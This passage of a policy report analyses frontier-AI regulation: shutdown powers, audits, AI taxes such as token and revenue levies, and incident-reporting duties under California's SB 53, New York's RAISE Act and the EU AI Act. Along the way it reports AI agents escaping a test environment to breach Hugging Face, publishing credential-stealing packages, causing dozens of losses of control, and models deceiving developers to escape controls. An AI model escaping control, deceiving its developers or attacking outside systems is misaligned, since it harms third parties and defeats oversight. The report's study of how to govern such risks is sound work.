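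The exclusion arguably does not apply here, because the bill defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment, and the agents' environment was no longer controlled once they had reached the internet. But the bill does not define "other structured testing", and a company's lawyers would surely rely on those words. Some exclusion makes sense, because developers need to provoke bad behaviour in the laboratory without treating every instance as a national incident. Congress could limit the exclusion to behaviour that stays inside the test environment.

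Even with that change, the power to order a shutdown would have done little in July because, according to OpenAI, nobody had identified the models responsible before Hugging Face stopped the intrusion.

### Principles before rules

Schuett and colleagues recommend that governments first require developers to follow high-level principles for safe development and deployment, then move towards specific rules as knowledge improves. They argue that the risks are poorly understood and change quickly, that many safety practices are new, and that developers are best placed to improve them. Detailed rules written under these conditions could soon be out of date and encourage box-ticking.

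Principles leave developers less certain about what the law requires and cost more to enforce. The proposal therefore depends on close oversight by regulators and third parties, and on urgently building up the regulator's expertise. A legislature that adopted the principles without the oversight would leave developers to judge their own compliance, which would be a mistake if, as Schuett and colleagues assume, developers' incentives do not match the public interest.

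They also assume that regulators have limited expertise but can assess a company's practices better than they can write detailed rules. This is plausible, since finding faults in a plan is usually easier than writing one, but the assessment may still be too hard for a small state office. Illinois has adopted the flexible part of the approach, but its audit provision leaves open who should judge whether a framework is adequate. The European Commission has the legal power to make that judgment but may not have enough people who can do so.

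Events in 2026 support writing a few specific rules now, which Schuett and colleagues also allow. OpenAI's training run continued for two hours after the alleged escape of 20 September, so a legislature could, for example, require a run to stop automatically when monitoring detects forbidden internet access. An inspector could check compliance, and the rule does not depend on any unsettled theory of how models work. Nobody could yet write an equally specific rule on how much testing proves that a model will not deceive its developer.

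### Objections to mandates

Even a flexible mandate can become outdated because of how it defines who is covered. Ball expects a fixed threshold to cover more models as the frontier advances, including those of smaller firms that might be unable to comply. He also points out that many thresholds missed the first "reasoning" models, which owed much of their ability to reinforcement learning after the initial training. Illinois addresses the second problem by counting the computation used in later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. The Kill Switch Act would have officials update its definitions every year.

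Neither answer fully addresses falling costs. Ball expects an expensive capability to become about ten times cheaper within a year. At that rate, a year after a system was built with $100 million of computing, another company could reproduce it for about $10 million, far below the bill's threshold. Ball would prefer to regulate the company and all of its models. This would prevent a large developer from avoiding regulation through the way it designs a single model, but it would not cover a small company that had copied a capability.

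Critics can also object that a company will choose a lenient auditor. SB 315 bans fees that depend on the audit's result, but an auditor who wants next year's contract still has a reason to be lenient, especially in an industry with so few possible clients. Registration, as in AB 1405, gives auditors a reputation to protect. A stronger remedy would be for the state to choose the auditor and charge the developer. The Kill Switch Act avoids the problem for emergency orders by having the department verify compliance itself, through audits, remote data or on-site inspections.

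However, public inspection requires government staff who can examine a frontier model, and such people are scarce. Gottheimer argues that outside testing organisations lack the capacity and security clearances to replace government reviews. The shortage is easier to manage because there are few developers. Illinois will need perhaps a dozen audits a year and has left almost 18 months between signing the law and the start of the audit duty. Prior approval is harder to staff because reviewers must judge each new model within weeks. For the next few years, this is a good reason to prefer periodic audits for most risks and to reserve advance review for those, such as help with biological weapons, where a mistake might be impossible to undo after release.

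Mandates can also protect large companies from new competitors, since an audit or a legal department costs a small firm a larger share of its income. The $500 million revenue threshold in SB 315 avoids most of this problem, and a company that crosses it has at least 90 days before the audit duty begins. The European Union has no such threshold in Article 55, so a young company with one very large model has to meet all the duties and faces the €15 million maximum fine, however small its turnover.

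A mandate is most useful for precautions that benefit outsiders more than the developer, and these precautions cost the developer money. Some supporters deny that there is much of a trade-off. In a release from Rep. Lieu's office, one predicts that developers who can monitor and shut down their agents will ship faster and win customers in riskier markets. If that were always true, companies would build these controls without a law.

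## Levies on AI companies, computing and use

A levy lets a company choose how to act as long as it pays. By autumn 2026, members of Congress had proposed levies on AI companies' revenue, shares, electricity and tokens (the small pieces of text or data that a model processes), and New York had enacted a charge to fund the supervision of frontier developers. Gordon and Patel, in *AI Tax Debate Misses The Threat That's Already Here*, complained that the debate had jumped to "which tax?" before lawmakers had settled on a goal.

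### What the money is for

Most taxes exist to raise revenue, some redistribute it, and others try to change behaviour. A tax scholar in Marquette University's *Can Tax Policy Help Us Control Artificial Intelligence?* (2025) estimates that the essential parts of the US tax code would fill perhaps 150 pages, and that the other 4,850 are there to encourage some activities and discourage others. AI taxes could also fund regulators, according to a paper featured on TaxProf Blog, which lists this use alongside correcting harm and sharing out AI's costs and gains.

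These purposes call for different designs. A tax meant to change behaviour brings in little if it succeeds, whereas one meant to raise revenue works best when companies continue the taxed activity. In the earlier example, the charge on each risky test falls from $20,000 to $2,000 once the developer improves its containment, so the state collects 90% less. That is a success if the aim was to prevent break-ins, but a problem if the legislature had already promised the money to schools. A cost-recovery fee needs to raise only what the regulator spends.

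### What a government can tax

A company that pays a levy to the state often doesn't bear the full cost. Suppose a developer charges $10 for a million tokens and has to pay a levy of $0.50 on them. If it raises its price to $10.30, its customers bear $0.30 of the levy and its investors bear $0.20. Economists call this division the incidence of a tax. It depends largely on how easily customers can switch to another supplier, so a levy that all rivals pay is easier to pass on than one that only one firm pays.

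The table applies this reasoning to the main possible tax bases. The third column gives what ordinary tax economics suggests, not measured results.

| What the state taxes | Who pays the state | Who probably bears the cost | How officials measure it | How companies avoid it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | The developer | Investors at first, customers later | Records of chip use | Train abroad, or get the same ability from less computing |
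| Tokens | The seller of access to the model | Mostly customers, if rivals pay too | Billing records | Redefine the token, or run a downloaded model in-house |
| Revenue | The seller of AI services | Customers and investors | Company accounts | Bundle AI with other products, or sell through an affiliate |
| Chips | The buyer or importer | Data-centre operators and the developers who rent from them | Sales and customs records | Buy and run the chips abroad |
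| Data centres | The owner or operator | Developers and other cloud customers | Electricity meters, property values | Build somewhere else |
| Profits | Any profitable company | Mostly shareholders | Tax returns | Move profits to a low-tax country |

A tax on profits is the hardest to pass on to customers. A company that already charges the most profitable price has no reason to change it when the state takes a share of the profit. But *34 Ways to Tax AI* (Ramzanali, 2026) points out that the leading developers, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, make losses and so pay no federal corporate income tax. Their suppliers and distributors do make profits, but Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia together received $75 billion in federal tax breaks in 2025.

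A revenue tax applies even to companies that make no profit, which makes it attractive to the treasury but dangerous for the companies. If developers could not pass any of it on, a 3% tax on revenue would take 30% of profit from a developer with a 10% margin, but only 7.5% from one with a 40% margin, and it would increase the losses of a developer that was already losing money.

Legislatures already use training compute to decide which developers to regulate, which makes it an obvious candidate for the base of a safety levy. But a levy on compute would tax a careful training run as much as a careless one of equal size. It would also reward developers for finding ways to train equally capable models with less compute, and a compute threshold misses those models.

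Chips and data centres are easy to count and hard to hide, but they also store bank records and stream films, so a tax on them affects much more than AI. Albrecht, in *A compute tax is a REALLY dumb idea*, stresses that people use "compute tax" to mean either a tax on the stock of computing equipment or a tax on the flow of computation. A company pays the first even when its machines are idle, and the second only when it uses them.

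Korinek and Lockwood (2026), in *The Future of Tax Policy*, distinguish instead between AI services that people consume and AI that businesses use to produce other things. A family that pays for an AI tutor is consuming, while a drug company that uses the same model to search for medicines is investing. A tax on the company's tokens would raise the cost of every medicine it finds. A flat token tax would apply to both uses, but a value-added tax would fall only on the family, because businesses reclaim the tax on what they buy.

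*Public finance in the age of AI* (2026), Korinek and Lockwood's working paper behind that article, looks further ahead than most bills, to machines that can do virtually all economically valuable work. Such machines would gradually erode the taxes on labour income and then those on human consumption. According to the article, it may then become desirable to tax the resources that AI systems themselves accumulate. Korinek holds an unpaid seat on Anthropic's Economic Advisory Council. According to Brookings, Anthropic had no input into the analysis.

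### Charging by the token or by the dollar

A legislature that wants to tax tokens can charge a fixed sum per million tokens or a percentage of their price. This choice determines which models the tax affects most. The table compares a fixed levy of $0.50 per million output tokens (the ones a model produces) with a 2% tax on the price.

| Price per million output tokens | Fixed levy of $0.50, as a share of the price | Tax of 2%, in dollars |
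|---|---|---|
| $20 | 2.5% | $0.40 |
| $10 | 5% | $0.20 |
| $5 | 10% | $0.10 |
| $1 | 50% | $0.02 |

The fixed levy is a larger share of the price for cheap models, which are usually the less capable ones, and that share grows as prices fall. If the price of a given capability drops tenfold in a year, as Ball expects, a levy that started at 5% of the price reaches 50% within twelve months without any vote to raise it. The percentage tax remains the same share of the price, but after such a drop the state needs ten times as many sales to collect the same amount.

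Casar, the Texas congressman behind the main federal token bill, observes in an op-ed on his website that AI companies already count tokens to charge their largest customers. The economist Douglas Holtz-Eakin doubts that this makes tokens easy to measure for tax. In Bloomberg Government's *Nations Are Angling for Ways to Tax AI. Defining How Is Elusive* (2026), he asks how an official is supposed to identify one token. Each developer decides how its model cuts up text, so a company that made its tokens twice as long would count half as many and owe half as much under a fixed levy per token. Under a percentage tax it would gain nothing, because each token would sell for twice as much.

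### The AI Tax and Work Protection Act

Casar and two other Democrats, Valerie Foushee of North Carolina and Sara Jacobs of California, introduced the *AI Tax and Work Protection Act* (H.R. 10044) on 6 August 2026. The bill went to the House committees on Education and Workforce and on Ways and Means (U.S. Congress, 2026).

*A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs* (Osmonbekov, 2026) describes a bill that would charge a large AI company the greater of 2% of the value of its tokens or 3% of its revenue from AI services and certain dealings with affiliates. Those rates would apply while unemployment is at or below 5% and would increase as unemployment rises above that level. According to an unofficial summary by PolicyRisk, all the receipts would go into a trust fund. The fund would pay for a new Work Protection Administration, which would give grants to states, cities, nonprofits, unions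 and others to create jobs in fields such as housing, infrastructure, child care and elder care.

In an interview excerpted on TaxProf Blog, Casar said that the bill has two bases to stop companies from gaming the tax by redefining the token. At the opening rates, the "token tax" will usually be a tax on revenue. A company that sold $10 billion of tokens and nothing else would owe $300 million, because the revenue calculation gives that amount and the token calculation gives only $200 million. The token calculation gives the higher figure only if the tokens are worth more than one and a half times the revenue, which could happen if a company gave many of them away and officials valued them at the market price.

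Open-weight models, which anybody can download and run, are harder to tax because the developer may sell nothing. The Office of Rep. Greg Casar's *Casar Leads Introduction of New Bill To Protect Workers* (2026) says that the company deploying such a model would pay the tax if it used the model to reduce its workforce costs. An inspector would have to establish why the company had deployed the model, and few companies would admit that they did so to avoid hiring.

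Casar wants the tax to slow job losses as well as pay for new jobs, but the opening rates are too low to slow them much. If a firm can replace a $60,000 employee with a $10,000 AI service, a 3% tax adds at most $300 to that cost, and the firm still saves at least $49,700. The tax would change the decision only where the employee and the service already cost nearly the same.

The tax is more substantial as a source of money, though still small relative to the problem it addresses. A company with $70 billion of taxable revenue would owe $2.1 billion. This equals the maximum fine for a provider of general-purpose models with that turnover under Article 101 of the EU's AI Act, but the company would owe the tax every year, even if it had broken no rule. If a public job costs $70,000 a year, $2.1 billion would pay for 30,000 jobs. A million jobs would cost $70 billion, so funding public jobs during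 mass unemployment would require much higher tax rates or a much larger industry.

The unemployment trigger is meant to bring in those higher rates. But unemployment also rises for reasons unrelated to AI. After a banking crisis, for example, the bill would raise taxes on AI companies just as their customers were cutting their spending. Spending the revenue on jobs immediately would offset some of the damage.

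### Shares, electricity and tax breaks

A bill from Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont would impose a one-time tax, payable in stock, on companies whose gross receipts from AI exceed $200 million, according to Thomson Reuters' *Sanders calls for tax on systemically important AI activity payable in equity*. The bill, the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, sets the amount so that the federal government ends up with 50% of the company's equity. A company with 100 million shares that paid by issuing new ones would have to issue another 100 million. Companies with other lines of business would first separate them from the AI business.

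CPA Practice Advisor's *Sovereign Wealth Fund Tax on AI Companies Unveiled by Sanders* reports that the fund could not sell its shares, that Congress could spend 5% of their average market value each year, and that Sanders expects initial dividends of about $1,000 a person. Dividends for some 340 million people would cost $340 billion a year, which is 5% of $6.8 trillion. For the government's half to be worth $6.8 trillion, the taxed companies would together have to be worth about $13.6 trillion. The estimate therefore seems to depend on the bill extending well beyond OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to the companies that own data centres and computing infrastructure.

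Senator Ron Wyden of Oregon would start by cutting tax breaks that companies already get. A white paper from the Democratic staff of the Senate Finance Committee (2026) proposes to remove investment incentives for data centres and to tax the centres through a new excise, citing energy prices, drained resources and upheaval at work. As Leddy explains in *Experts unpack proliferating AI tax proposals*, one of those incentives is 100% bonus depreciation, which lets a company deduct the whole cost of equipment in the year of purchase. At the federal rate of 21%, a profitable company that spends $1 billion on servers saves $210 million in tax immediately. If it spread the deduction evenly over five years, it would save $42 million a year, so the benefit of bonus depreciation is getting the same total sooner.

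Other proposals differ in what they tax or how they would spend the revenue. Senator Elizabeth Warren suggests an excise on data centres' energy use, and Mallory McMorrow, a Michigan state senator, suggests a token tax on commercial uses that would fund apprenticeships, according to Roll Call's *Artificial intelligence becomes ripe target for taxes* (2026). Kumaresan's *AI Tax Coming?* (2026) reported that Senator Brian Schatz of Hawaii has planned a "progressive non-deductible excise tax" on AI companies' revenue. Some business people also support taxing AI. Osmonbekov notes that Bill Gates has called for a tax on tokens and robots, and that the founder of the search company DuckDuckGo said the company would be willing to pay a 10% tax on its token use.

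Of the 34 taxes in Ramzanali's catalogue, ten fall on data centres, two on chips, three on data, ten on AI companies and their products, and four on employers who automate. The other five are general reforms, such as higher taxes on capital gains. He does not recommend any of the 34 over the others, although he has publicly supported the idea behind Casar's bill.

### Levies and safety

Almost none of these proposals is meant to make models safer. Ramzanali wants taxes to make companies pay their share, cover the costs that data centres impose on their neighbours, discourage layoffs and speculative investment, and limit concentrated power. His list has no levy on dangerous capabilities, risky tests or safety incidents. Gordon and Patel mention lawmakers who worry about AI's consequences for global security, but the taxes they describe would fall on computing power, energy and windfall profits.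 A developer that spent twice as much on containment would owe the same under any of these. The Sanders bill could affect safety indirectly, if the government's shares carried votes and officials used them to change how a company tests its models.

New York has enacted a levy clearly tied to safety. Its Responsible AI Safety and Education Act (RAISE Act) took its final form on 27 March 2026 and takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026). Under the text published by the New York State Senate, large frontier developers must pay the direct and indirect costs of administering the Act "in pro rata shares". They may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state without filing a disclosure statement and paying their share. A company that fails to pay on time faces a penalty equal to what it owes.

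This cost-recovery fee was a late addition to the bill and is not in California's law, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. The money supports a new office in the Department of Financial Services, which had opened its registration portal by November, according to National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* (2026).

The Act does not say what the shares should be proportional to. *Нью-Йорк усиливает контроль за ИИ*, a Russian-language article from Finance.ua, puts the state's budget for implementing the Act at $10.4 million. If this figure is right and three developers with revenues of $70 billion, $29 billion and $1 billion split the whole cost, equal shares would be about $3.5 million each, or 0.35% of the smallest company's revenue. Shares based on revenue would cost the largest $7.28 million and the smallest $104,000, or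 about 0.01% of each company's revenue. Revenue-based shares seem fairer, and they would be less of an obstacle to a company that had just crossed the threshold.

Either way, the sums are tiny compared with the $2.1 billion in the earlier example, and the fee contributes to safety only through what the office does with the money. It could ease the shortage of public staff who can examine a frontier model, as long as the state pays enough to hire them. Relying on a handful of companies for funding could make the office reluctant to upset them, but the risk is lower than with the auditors in Illinois, because the companies must pay the fee and can't choose their supervisor.

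### Slower, elsewhere or more expensive

Opponents mainly argue that a tax on AI would hold it back. The Reason Foundation's *A ‘compute tax’ is the wrong answer* warns of slower innovation, smaller productivity gains and weaker American competitiveness. How serious this is depends on the rate. If prices fell steadily by a factor of ten each year, a customer facing a 3% surcharge would be paying the old price again in about five days. The same rate could do more harm to a developer that had to absorb it while losing money. A fixed levy would be a real deterrent if falling prices had made it equal to half the price.

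A company might also move abroad to avoid a tax. Senator Mike Rounds of South Dakota told Roll Call that if the government starts to tax AI, "you slow it down, and it goes elsewhere", and he would prefer that it not go to China. This objection is strong against taxes on training runs or new data centres, which a company can place abroad, but weaker against taxes on sales. Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026), in *Position*, propose a surcharge on the use of models at the point of sale, so that the tax depends on where people use AI, not where the model is hosted. A developer that moved its servers from Texas to Norway would still owe tax on its American customers. However, collecting from a foreign seller with no American office would be difficult, and a downloaded model involves no sale. New York's fee resembles a sales tax because it covers models that developers deploy or operate in the state, wherever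 the company has its headquarters.

If a tax is meant to reduce AI use, developers can pass it on to users without defeating its purpose, because the higher price discourages use. Passing it on does defeat the purpose if the state wants the owners of AI companies to share their gains, since students and small businesses end up paying instead. To share those gains, many economists would let companies use as much AI as is profitable and then tax the profits, an argument that TaxProf Blog also reports. Casar replies that profits may have nothing to do with AI, while a tax on AI itself raises more as companies use more of it.

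According to Leddy, experts across the political spectrum want a neutral tax code, one that neither favours nor penalises AI. Neutrality is a stronger argument for ending special treatment for data centres than for a new excise. But Wyden's plan isn't neutral either if factories keep the bonus depreciation that data centres lose. Some opponents of AI taxes want neutrality written into law. Taxpayers Protection Alliance's *Taxing Bias* (2025) reports that the American Legislative Exchange Council, which drafts model bills for state legislators, adopted one in July 2025 that would bar states from taxes that unfairly disadvantage AI. The current code already taxes capital more lightly than labour, Ramzanali notes, so a rule that only forbids disadvantages would leave that advantage in place.

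Much of this debate depends on whether AI will mostly help workers or replace them, which nobody yet knows. Economists have usually held that taxing machines hurts workers by depriving them of tools. The economist Philip Trammell and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argue that advanced robots and AI will undermine this view. Albrecht replies that it holds until the robots have completely taken over. *AI Deceleration (or Acceleration) by Taxation* (Choi and Connell, 2026) extends a leading economic model of automation and concludes that any fixed policy is "unacceptably fragile", because it commits the government in advance to one answer. That counts equally against a permanent tax on AI and permanent tax breaks for AI hardware. Casar's unemployment trigger is at least an attempt to adjust the rate as conditions change. The Tax Foundation prefers changes it considers justified in any scenario,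 such as shifting towards taxes on consumption and reforming unemployment insurance.

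## Duties to disclose and report

An information duty does not require a developer to change its underlying conduct, so whether it makes anyone safer depends on who receives the information and what they can do with it.

### Four duties with different readers

A duty to publish makes a document public and relies on customers, journalists, researchers or investors to object to what they read. A confidential report goes only to officials, so it can include trade secrets and security details that would be dangerous to publish, but outsiders won't notice if officials ignore it. An incident report is most useful to people who can limit the damage or prevent a repeat, including other developers with the same weakness. Registration makes a company or model known to an authority before anything goes wrong.

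Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues (2024), in *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, proposed sorting information by recipient. Only governments would receive details of current and planned training runs, which are commercially sensitive. Governments, other developers and independent experts would all receive test results, descriptions of safeguards, and reports of incidents and near misses. A developer would see its rivals' safety information only if it contributed its own. Some information can be hard to sort this way, since a new method of making a model behave as intended may be both a safeguard and a commercial advantage.

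Kolt and colleagues also wrote that a government recipient needs secure storage, technical competence, independence, and the resources and legal power to respond. A legislature can easily neglect those resources and powers when it adds a new report to an existing agency's duties.

If customers may use only registered models, a duty to register works much like a licence that the state grants automatically and can withdraw. Hadfield (2026), in *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance*, describes such a scheme, which she, Tino Cuéllar and Tim O'Reilly first proposed in 2023. Developers would tell a national registry, in confidence, how much computation and data they had used to train their most advanced models, which tests they had run and what risks they knew of. They would not have to meet any safety standard. But commercial buyers would have to check that a model was registered,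 as employers check that a new employee may legally work, and stop using it if officials suspended its registration.

### How disclosure is supposed to change conduct

In *Full Disclosure* (2007), Archon Fung, Mary Graham and David Weil set out the usual account of how disclosure works. A company discloses information, people use it in their decisions, and the company changes its conduct in response. Fung, Graham and Weil thought disclosure was most likely to succeed when the information becomes part of choices that both the company and the people using the information already make. For example, a diner who sees a poor hygiene grade on a restaurant's door can eat elsewhere, and the owner can see the loss of customers.

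A duty to report incidents can fail with frontier AI because the developer doesn't know what its models have done. Without a duty to monitor, a developer that checks its models less carefully has fewer incidents to report. OpenAI has asked California to require monitoring for potential serious incidents in models that are in training or under evaluation, according to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*.

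The information developers disclose may also be wrong or too vague to use. In a September 2026 executive order, Governor Newsom asked for proposals on having independent organisations verify developers' safety frameworks, transparency reports and risk assessments, as TheWrap reported in *California Gov. Gavin Newsom Signs Executive Order to Rein in AI*.

Accurate information changes a developer's behaviour only if its readers have a reason to act on it. With frontier models, this is probably where disclosure is most likely to fail. Customers choosing a coding assistant care about price and quality, while the risk of a model escaping during testing falls largely on outsiders. Hugging Face could not have protected itself by buying from a more careful developer. Publication may therefore be least effective against the externalities that most need correcting, unless investors, journalists or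 officials act where customers don't.

The last step fails when a company improves the document instead of its conduct. Losses at each step also multiply. No real figures exist, but as a hypothetical example, if developers noticed eight in ten escapes and reported half of those, and officials followed up half of the reports, only two in ten escapes would get any official attention (0.8 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.2).

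### California's SB 53, duty by duty

SB 53, which followed Newsom's veto of the stricter SB 1047, requires developers to publish information, submit confidential reports and report incidents. The table is based on National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026).

| Duty | Who owes it | Who receives it | When |
|---|---|---|---|
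| Framework for managing catastrophic risk | Large frontier developers | The public | Reviewed at least once a year |
| Transparency report | All frontier developers, with more detail from large ones | The public | Before deploying a new or substantially modified frontier model |
| Summary of catastrophic risks from internal use | Large frontier developers | Office of Emergency Services | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule |
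| Critical safety incident report | All frontier developers | Office of Emergency Services | Within 15 days of discovery |
| Urgent notice of an imminent risk of death or serious injury | All frontier developers | An appropriate authority | Within 24 hours |
| Notice of whistleblowers' rights | All frontier developers | Employees the law covers | While they work there |

The framework must explain how the developer uses national and international standards, sets its risk thresholds and applies safeguards. The developer must also implement the framework, as in Illinois.

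A large frontier developer that fails to publish or report, or makes materially false statements about its compliance, faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation. Only the attorney general can seek the penalty. Frontier developers with revenue below $500 million must also report incidents, but they don't face the penalty. Private citizens cannot sue over missing reports, although an employee can sue over retaliation. The whistleblower provisions give officials a source of information that the company doesn't control, which matters when the company decides what its formal reports contain.

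What counts as a critical safety incident is narrower than the name suggests. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* appears alongside the institute's proposed amendments to SB 53, which describe four categories:

- unauthorised access to a model's weights that causes death or bodily injury
- a loss of control that causes death or bodily injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised
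- deception by a model to escape its developer's controls, if this shows a materially increased catastrophic risk

If a foreign government stole the weights of an unreleased model and nobody was hurt, the first category would not apply. The fourth requires no injury, but LawAI objects that a developer cannot judge with confidence whether a single deception has materially increased the risk of a catastrophe. A company that prefers not to report can therefore easily decide that the risk has not materially increased.

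A developer's report of a qualifying event need only give the date, the reason the event qualifies, whether it involved internal use, and a short, plain description. SB 53 does not let the emergency office demand a technical investigation or a follow-up. The quarterly summaries cover only the assessments the developer chooses to make, so it can reduce what the state learns by assessing less.

Both the office and the attorney general can pass incident reports on to lawmakers, the governor, federal authorities and relevant state bodies. According to the text published by the California Legislature, they must strongly consider risks to trade secrets, public safety, cybersecurity and national security when sharing them. The reports are exempt from public-records requests, and the public gets only aggregated information once a year. Some secrecy is sensible, since a detailed account of an escape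 could help others cause one. But the statute doesn't provide for officials to warn other developers with the same weakness, who might be best able to use the information.

LawAI proposes replacing the injury tests with events that a developer can observe. Developers would have to report circumvention of controls, autonomous cyberattacks and unauthorised access to unreleased weights, whether or not harm followed. The proposal would also cover any foundation model belonging to a frontier developer, including those below the threshold of 10^26 operations. The public record doesn't show whether the internal model mainly responsible for the Hugging Face breach passed that threshold.

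A wider definition would produce more reports for the office to read. OpenAI has allegedly admitted to more than 80 losses of control. If five developers each reported 80 in a year, the office would receive 400, or about eight a week. A few competent investigators could handle that, but an office that only filed the reports would gain little from receiving more. LawAI therefore also recommends powers to compel records and testimony and to hire outside experts. According to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), California's own proposals of 18 November include wider incident reporting, but they are not yet law.

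Supporters of SB 53 can reply that it was meant as a beginning. Brookings' *What is California’s AI safety law* describes it as structured transparency that builds evidence for future regulation without freezing the technology. The California Legislature did not expect transparency to suffice, and wrote in the findings of *California SB 53* (2025) that collective safety would depend partly on developers "taking due care".

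### What SB 53 has produced so far

The published frameworks are the most visible result. Anthropic, for example, released a "Frontier Compliance Framework" in December 2025, shortly before the law took effect. Outsiders can compare these frameworks, but they cannot count the incident reports or read the quarterly summaries. Even if they could count the reports, a low number could mean safe models, poor detection or a narrow definition of an incident.

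In February 2026 the Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, alleged that OpenAI had broken SB 53 by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that its own framework called for. OpenAI had classified the model as having high cybersecurity capability. The company denied a breach, saying the framework required the safeguards only if a model with that capability could also work autonomously over long periods. The dispute shows that a developer can be legally bound by a framework it wrote and still contest what the framework requires.

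No penalty under SB 53 appears to be public. The California attorney general's November suit against OpenAI relies on older law. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* describes one claim under the state's Unfair Competition Law and another for public nuisance. The state seeks $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. If a court counted 80 violations by each of the two named defendants, one per incident, the total would be $400,000, less than half the maximum for a single violation of SB 53. A court might count violations differently, and the state also seeks an injunction and the surrender of profits.

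Much of the case concerns OpenAI's public statements about safety. The California Attorney General alleges that the company assured users it monitored its models robustly and tested them in secure environments, while failing to follow its own policies. Published commitments can change a company's conduct even if no customer reads them, because a state lawyer can compare them with what the company does. Unfortunately, this legal risk also gives companies a reason to promise less.

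Four nonprofits filed a separate suit against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX, also under the Unfair Competition Law. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) cites reported incidents at a university library, an Australian health database and a police department. If the allegations are right, the risk extends well beyond the one breach that drew most attention, but they are unproven, and plaintiffs naturally select the worst cases.

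### New York adds a register and a faster deadline

New York's RAISE Act, as amended in March 2026, broadly follows SB 53 in requiring developers to publish safety frameworks and report incidents, with civil penalties for violations. When Governor Kathy Hochul announced the agreed version in December 2025, her office said developers would have to report an incident within 72 hours of determining that it had occurred. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The bill that the legislature originally passed would also have forbidden developers to deploy a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the amended law dropped that prohibition.

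A 72-hour reporting deadline gives officials a better chance to intervene than a 15-day one. If a reporting duty had applied in the Hugging Face case, the 72-hour deadline would have fallen on 23 July and the 15-day deadline on 4 August, assuming OpenAI had determined at once that an incident had occurred.

Hadfield wrote that the United States had no registration regime specifically for AI. New York has begun to build one by requiring large developers to file a disclosure statement. The state places the duty on developers, whereas Hadfield would also require commercial buyers to check that a developer has registered. Checks by buyers would help most when a foreign developer has no New York office, because the state could still enforce the rule against its New York customers.

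### Europe's documents and its missing definition

Article 53 of the EU's AI Act applies to providers of general-purpose models, including many far from the frontier. Providers must keep technical documentation on matters such as training, testing and energy use, and supply it to the AI Office or national authorities on request. They must give companies that build products on the model enough information to understand its capabilities and limits. They must also publish a summary of the content used in training, using the AI Office's template, and have a policy for complying with copyright law. Free and open-source models are exempt from the first two duties unless they pose systemic risk.

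If the information for product builders reveals a weakness in a model, a hospital software company can test for it or choose another supplier. The training summary is more useful to an author who wants to know whether a developer has used her books. Neither disclosure is mainly meant to warn of catastrophic risk, which the Act leaves to Article 55.

Article 52 adds a duty close to registration. A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of its model meeting the threshold for systemic risk, or of learning that it will. The Commission then publishes a list of such models. Unlike a register of every advanced model, this list depends on providers recognising that their models meet the threshold.

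Providers of models with systemic risk must report "serious incidents" without undue delay. The Act defines these for AI systems, meaning particular setups built for use, and never adapted the definition to the underlying models. LawAI traces the mismatch to the drafting history: legislators first wrote the Act for systems and added the rules on models after ChatGPT's release. An incident is serious if it leads, directly or indirectly, to any of the following:

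- death or serious harm to a person's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

Harm to property is the only category that plausibly fits the Hugging Face breach. But "property" in this part of the Act seems to mean physical objects, and the agents did not damage any. So the breach, one of the best-known AI incidents of the year, would not count on a literal reading.

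The Commission has tried to fill the gap with guidelines that treat serious cybersecurity breaches related to a model as serious incidents, and mention cyberattacks and a model copying itself out of a secure environment. The Code of Practice also covers cybersecurity breaches to which a model has contributed, and signatories are expected to send a first report within five days of learning of their model's involvement. Neither document binds a court, but LawAI finds the broad reading convincing because reporting is meant to tell regulators about dangers that only the developer can see.

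It is also unclear whether the duty to report covers internal models. The Act mainly covers models on the EU market, and OpenAI never meant to release the prototype behind most of the breach. The company had a firmer reason to report because GPT-5.6 Sol also took part, although that model was released on 9 July, when the incident was already under way. If only the prototype had been involved, the duty would have been doubtful, even if the victim was European.

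OpenAI reported the Hugging Face breach to the AI Office. It did not report a May 2026 incident in which its agents flooded RubyGems, a registry of software packages, with hundreds of packages, some designed to steal users' credentials. It has not said whether it reported the June breach of an Australian government health portal. LawAI suggests that legal uncertainty may partly explain the difference. It proposes that the AI Office clarify the definition and treat companies that report all their incidents as acting in good faith. Aviation goes further and protects people from sanctions when they report incidents. Such protection makes candour less risky, but it should cover only the report, not careless conduct behind it. Otherwise a developer could escape responsibility by reporting an incident first.

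### What older disclosure laws achieved

The US Toxics Release Inventory is the most encouraging precedent. Congress created it in 1986, after the chemical disaster at Bhopal. It requires industrial plants to report how much of each listed chemical they release, but does not limit the releases. Hamilton (1995), in *Pollution as News*, found that on the day the first data came out, companies in the inventory lost an average of $4.1 million in market value relative to what general market movements would have predicted. Konar and Cohen (1997), in *Information as Regulation*, found that the companies with the largest unexpected price falls cut their emissions more than their industry peers did.

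Reported releases of the original chemicals fell by nearly half between 1988 and 1999, but not all of that decline can be attributed to the inventory. Other environmental laws became stricter during the same period, and every covered plant began reporting at once, so researchers have no natural comparison group. Actual releases may also have fallen less than reported releases. Bennear (2008), in *What Do We Really Know?*, estimated that plants dropping below the reporting threshold could account for as much as 40% of the decline recorded in Massachusetts. De Marchi and Hamilton (2006), in *Assessing the Accuracy of Self-Reported Data*, found that pollution monitors did not always show drops as large as companies reported.

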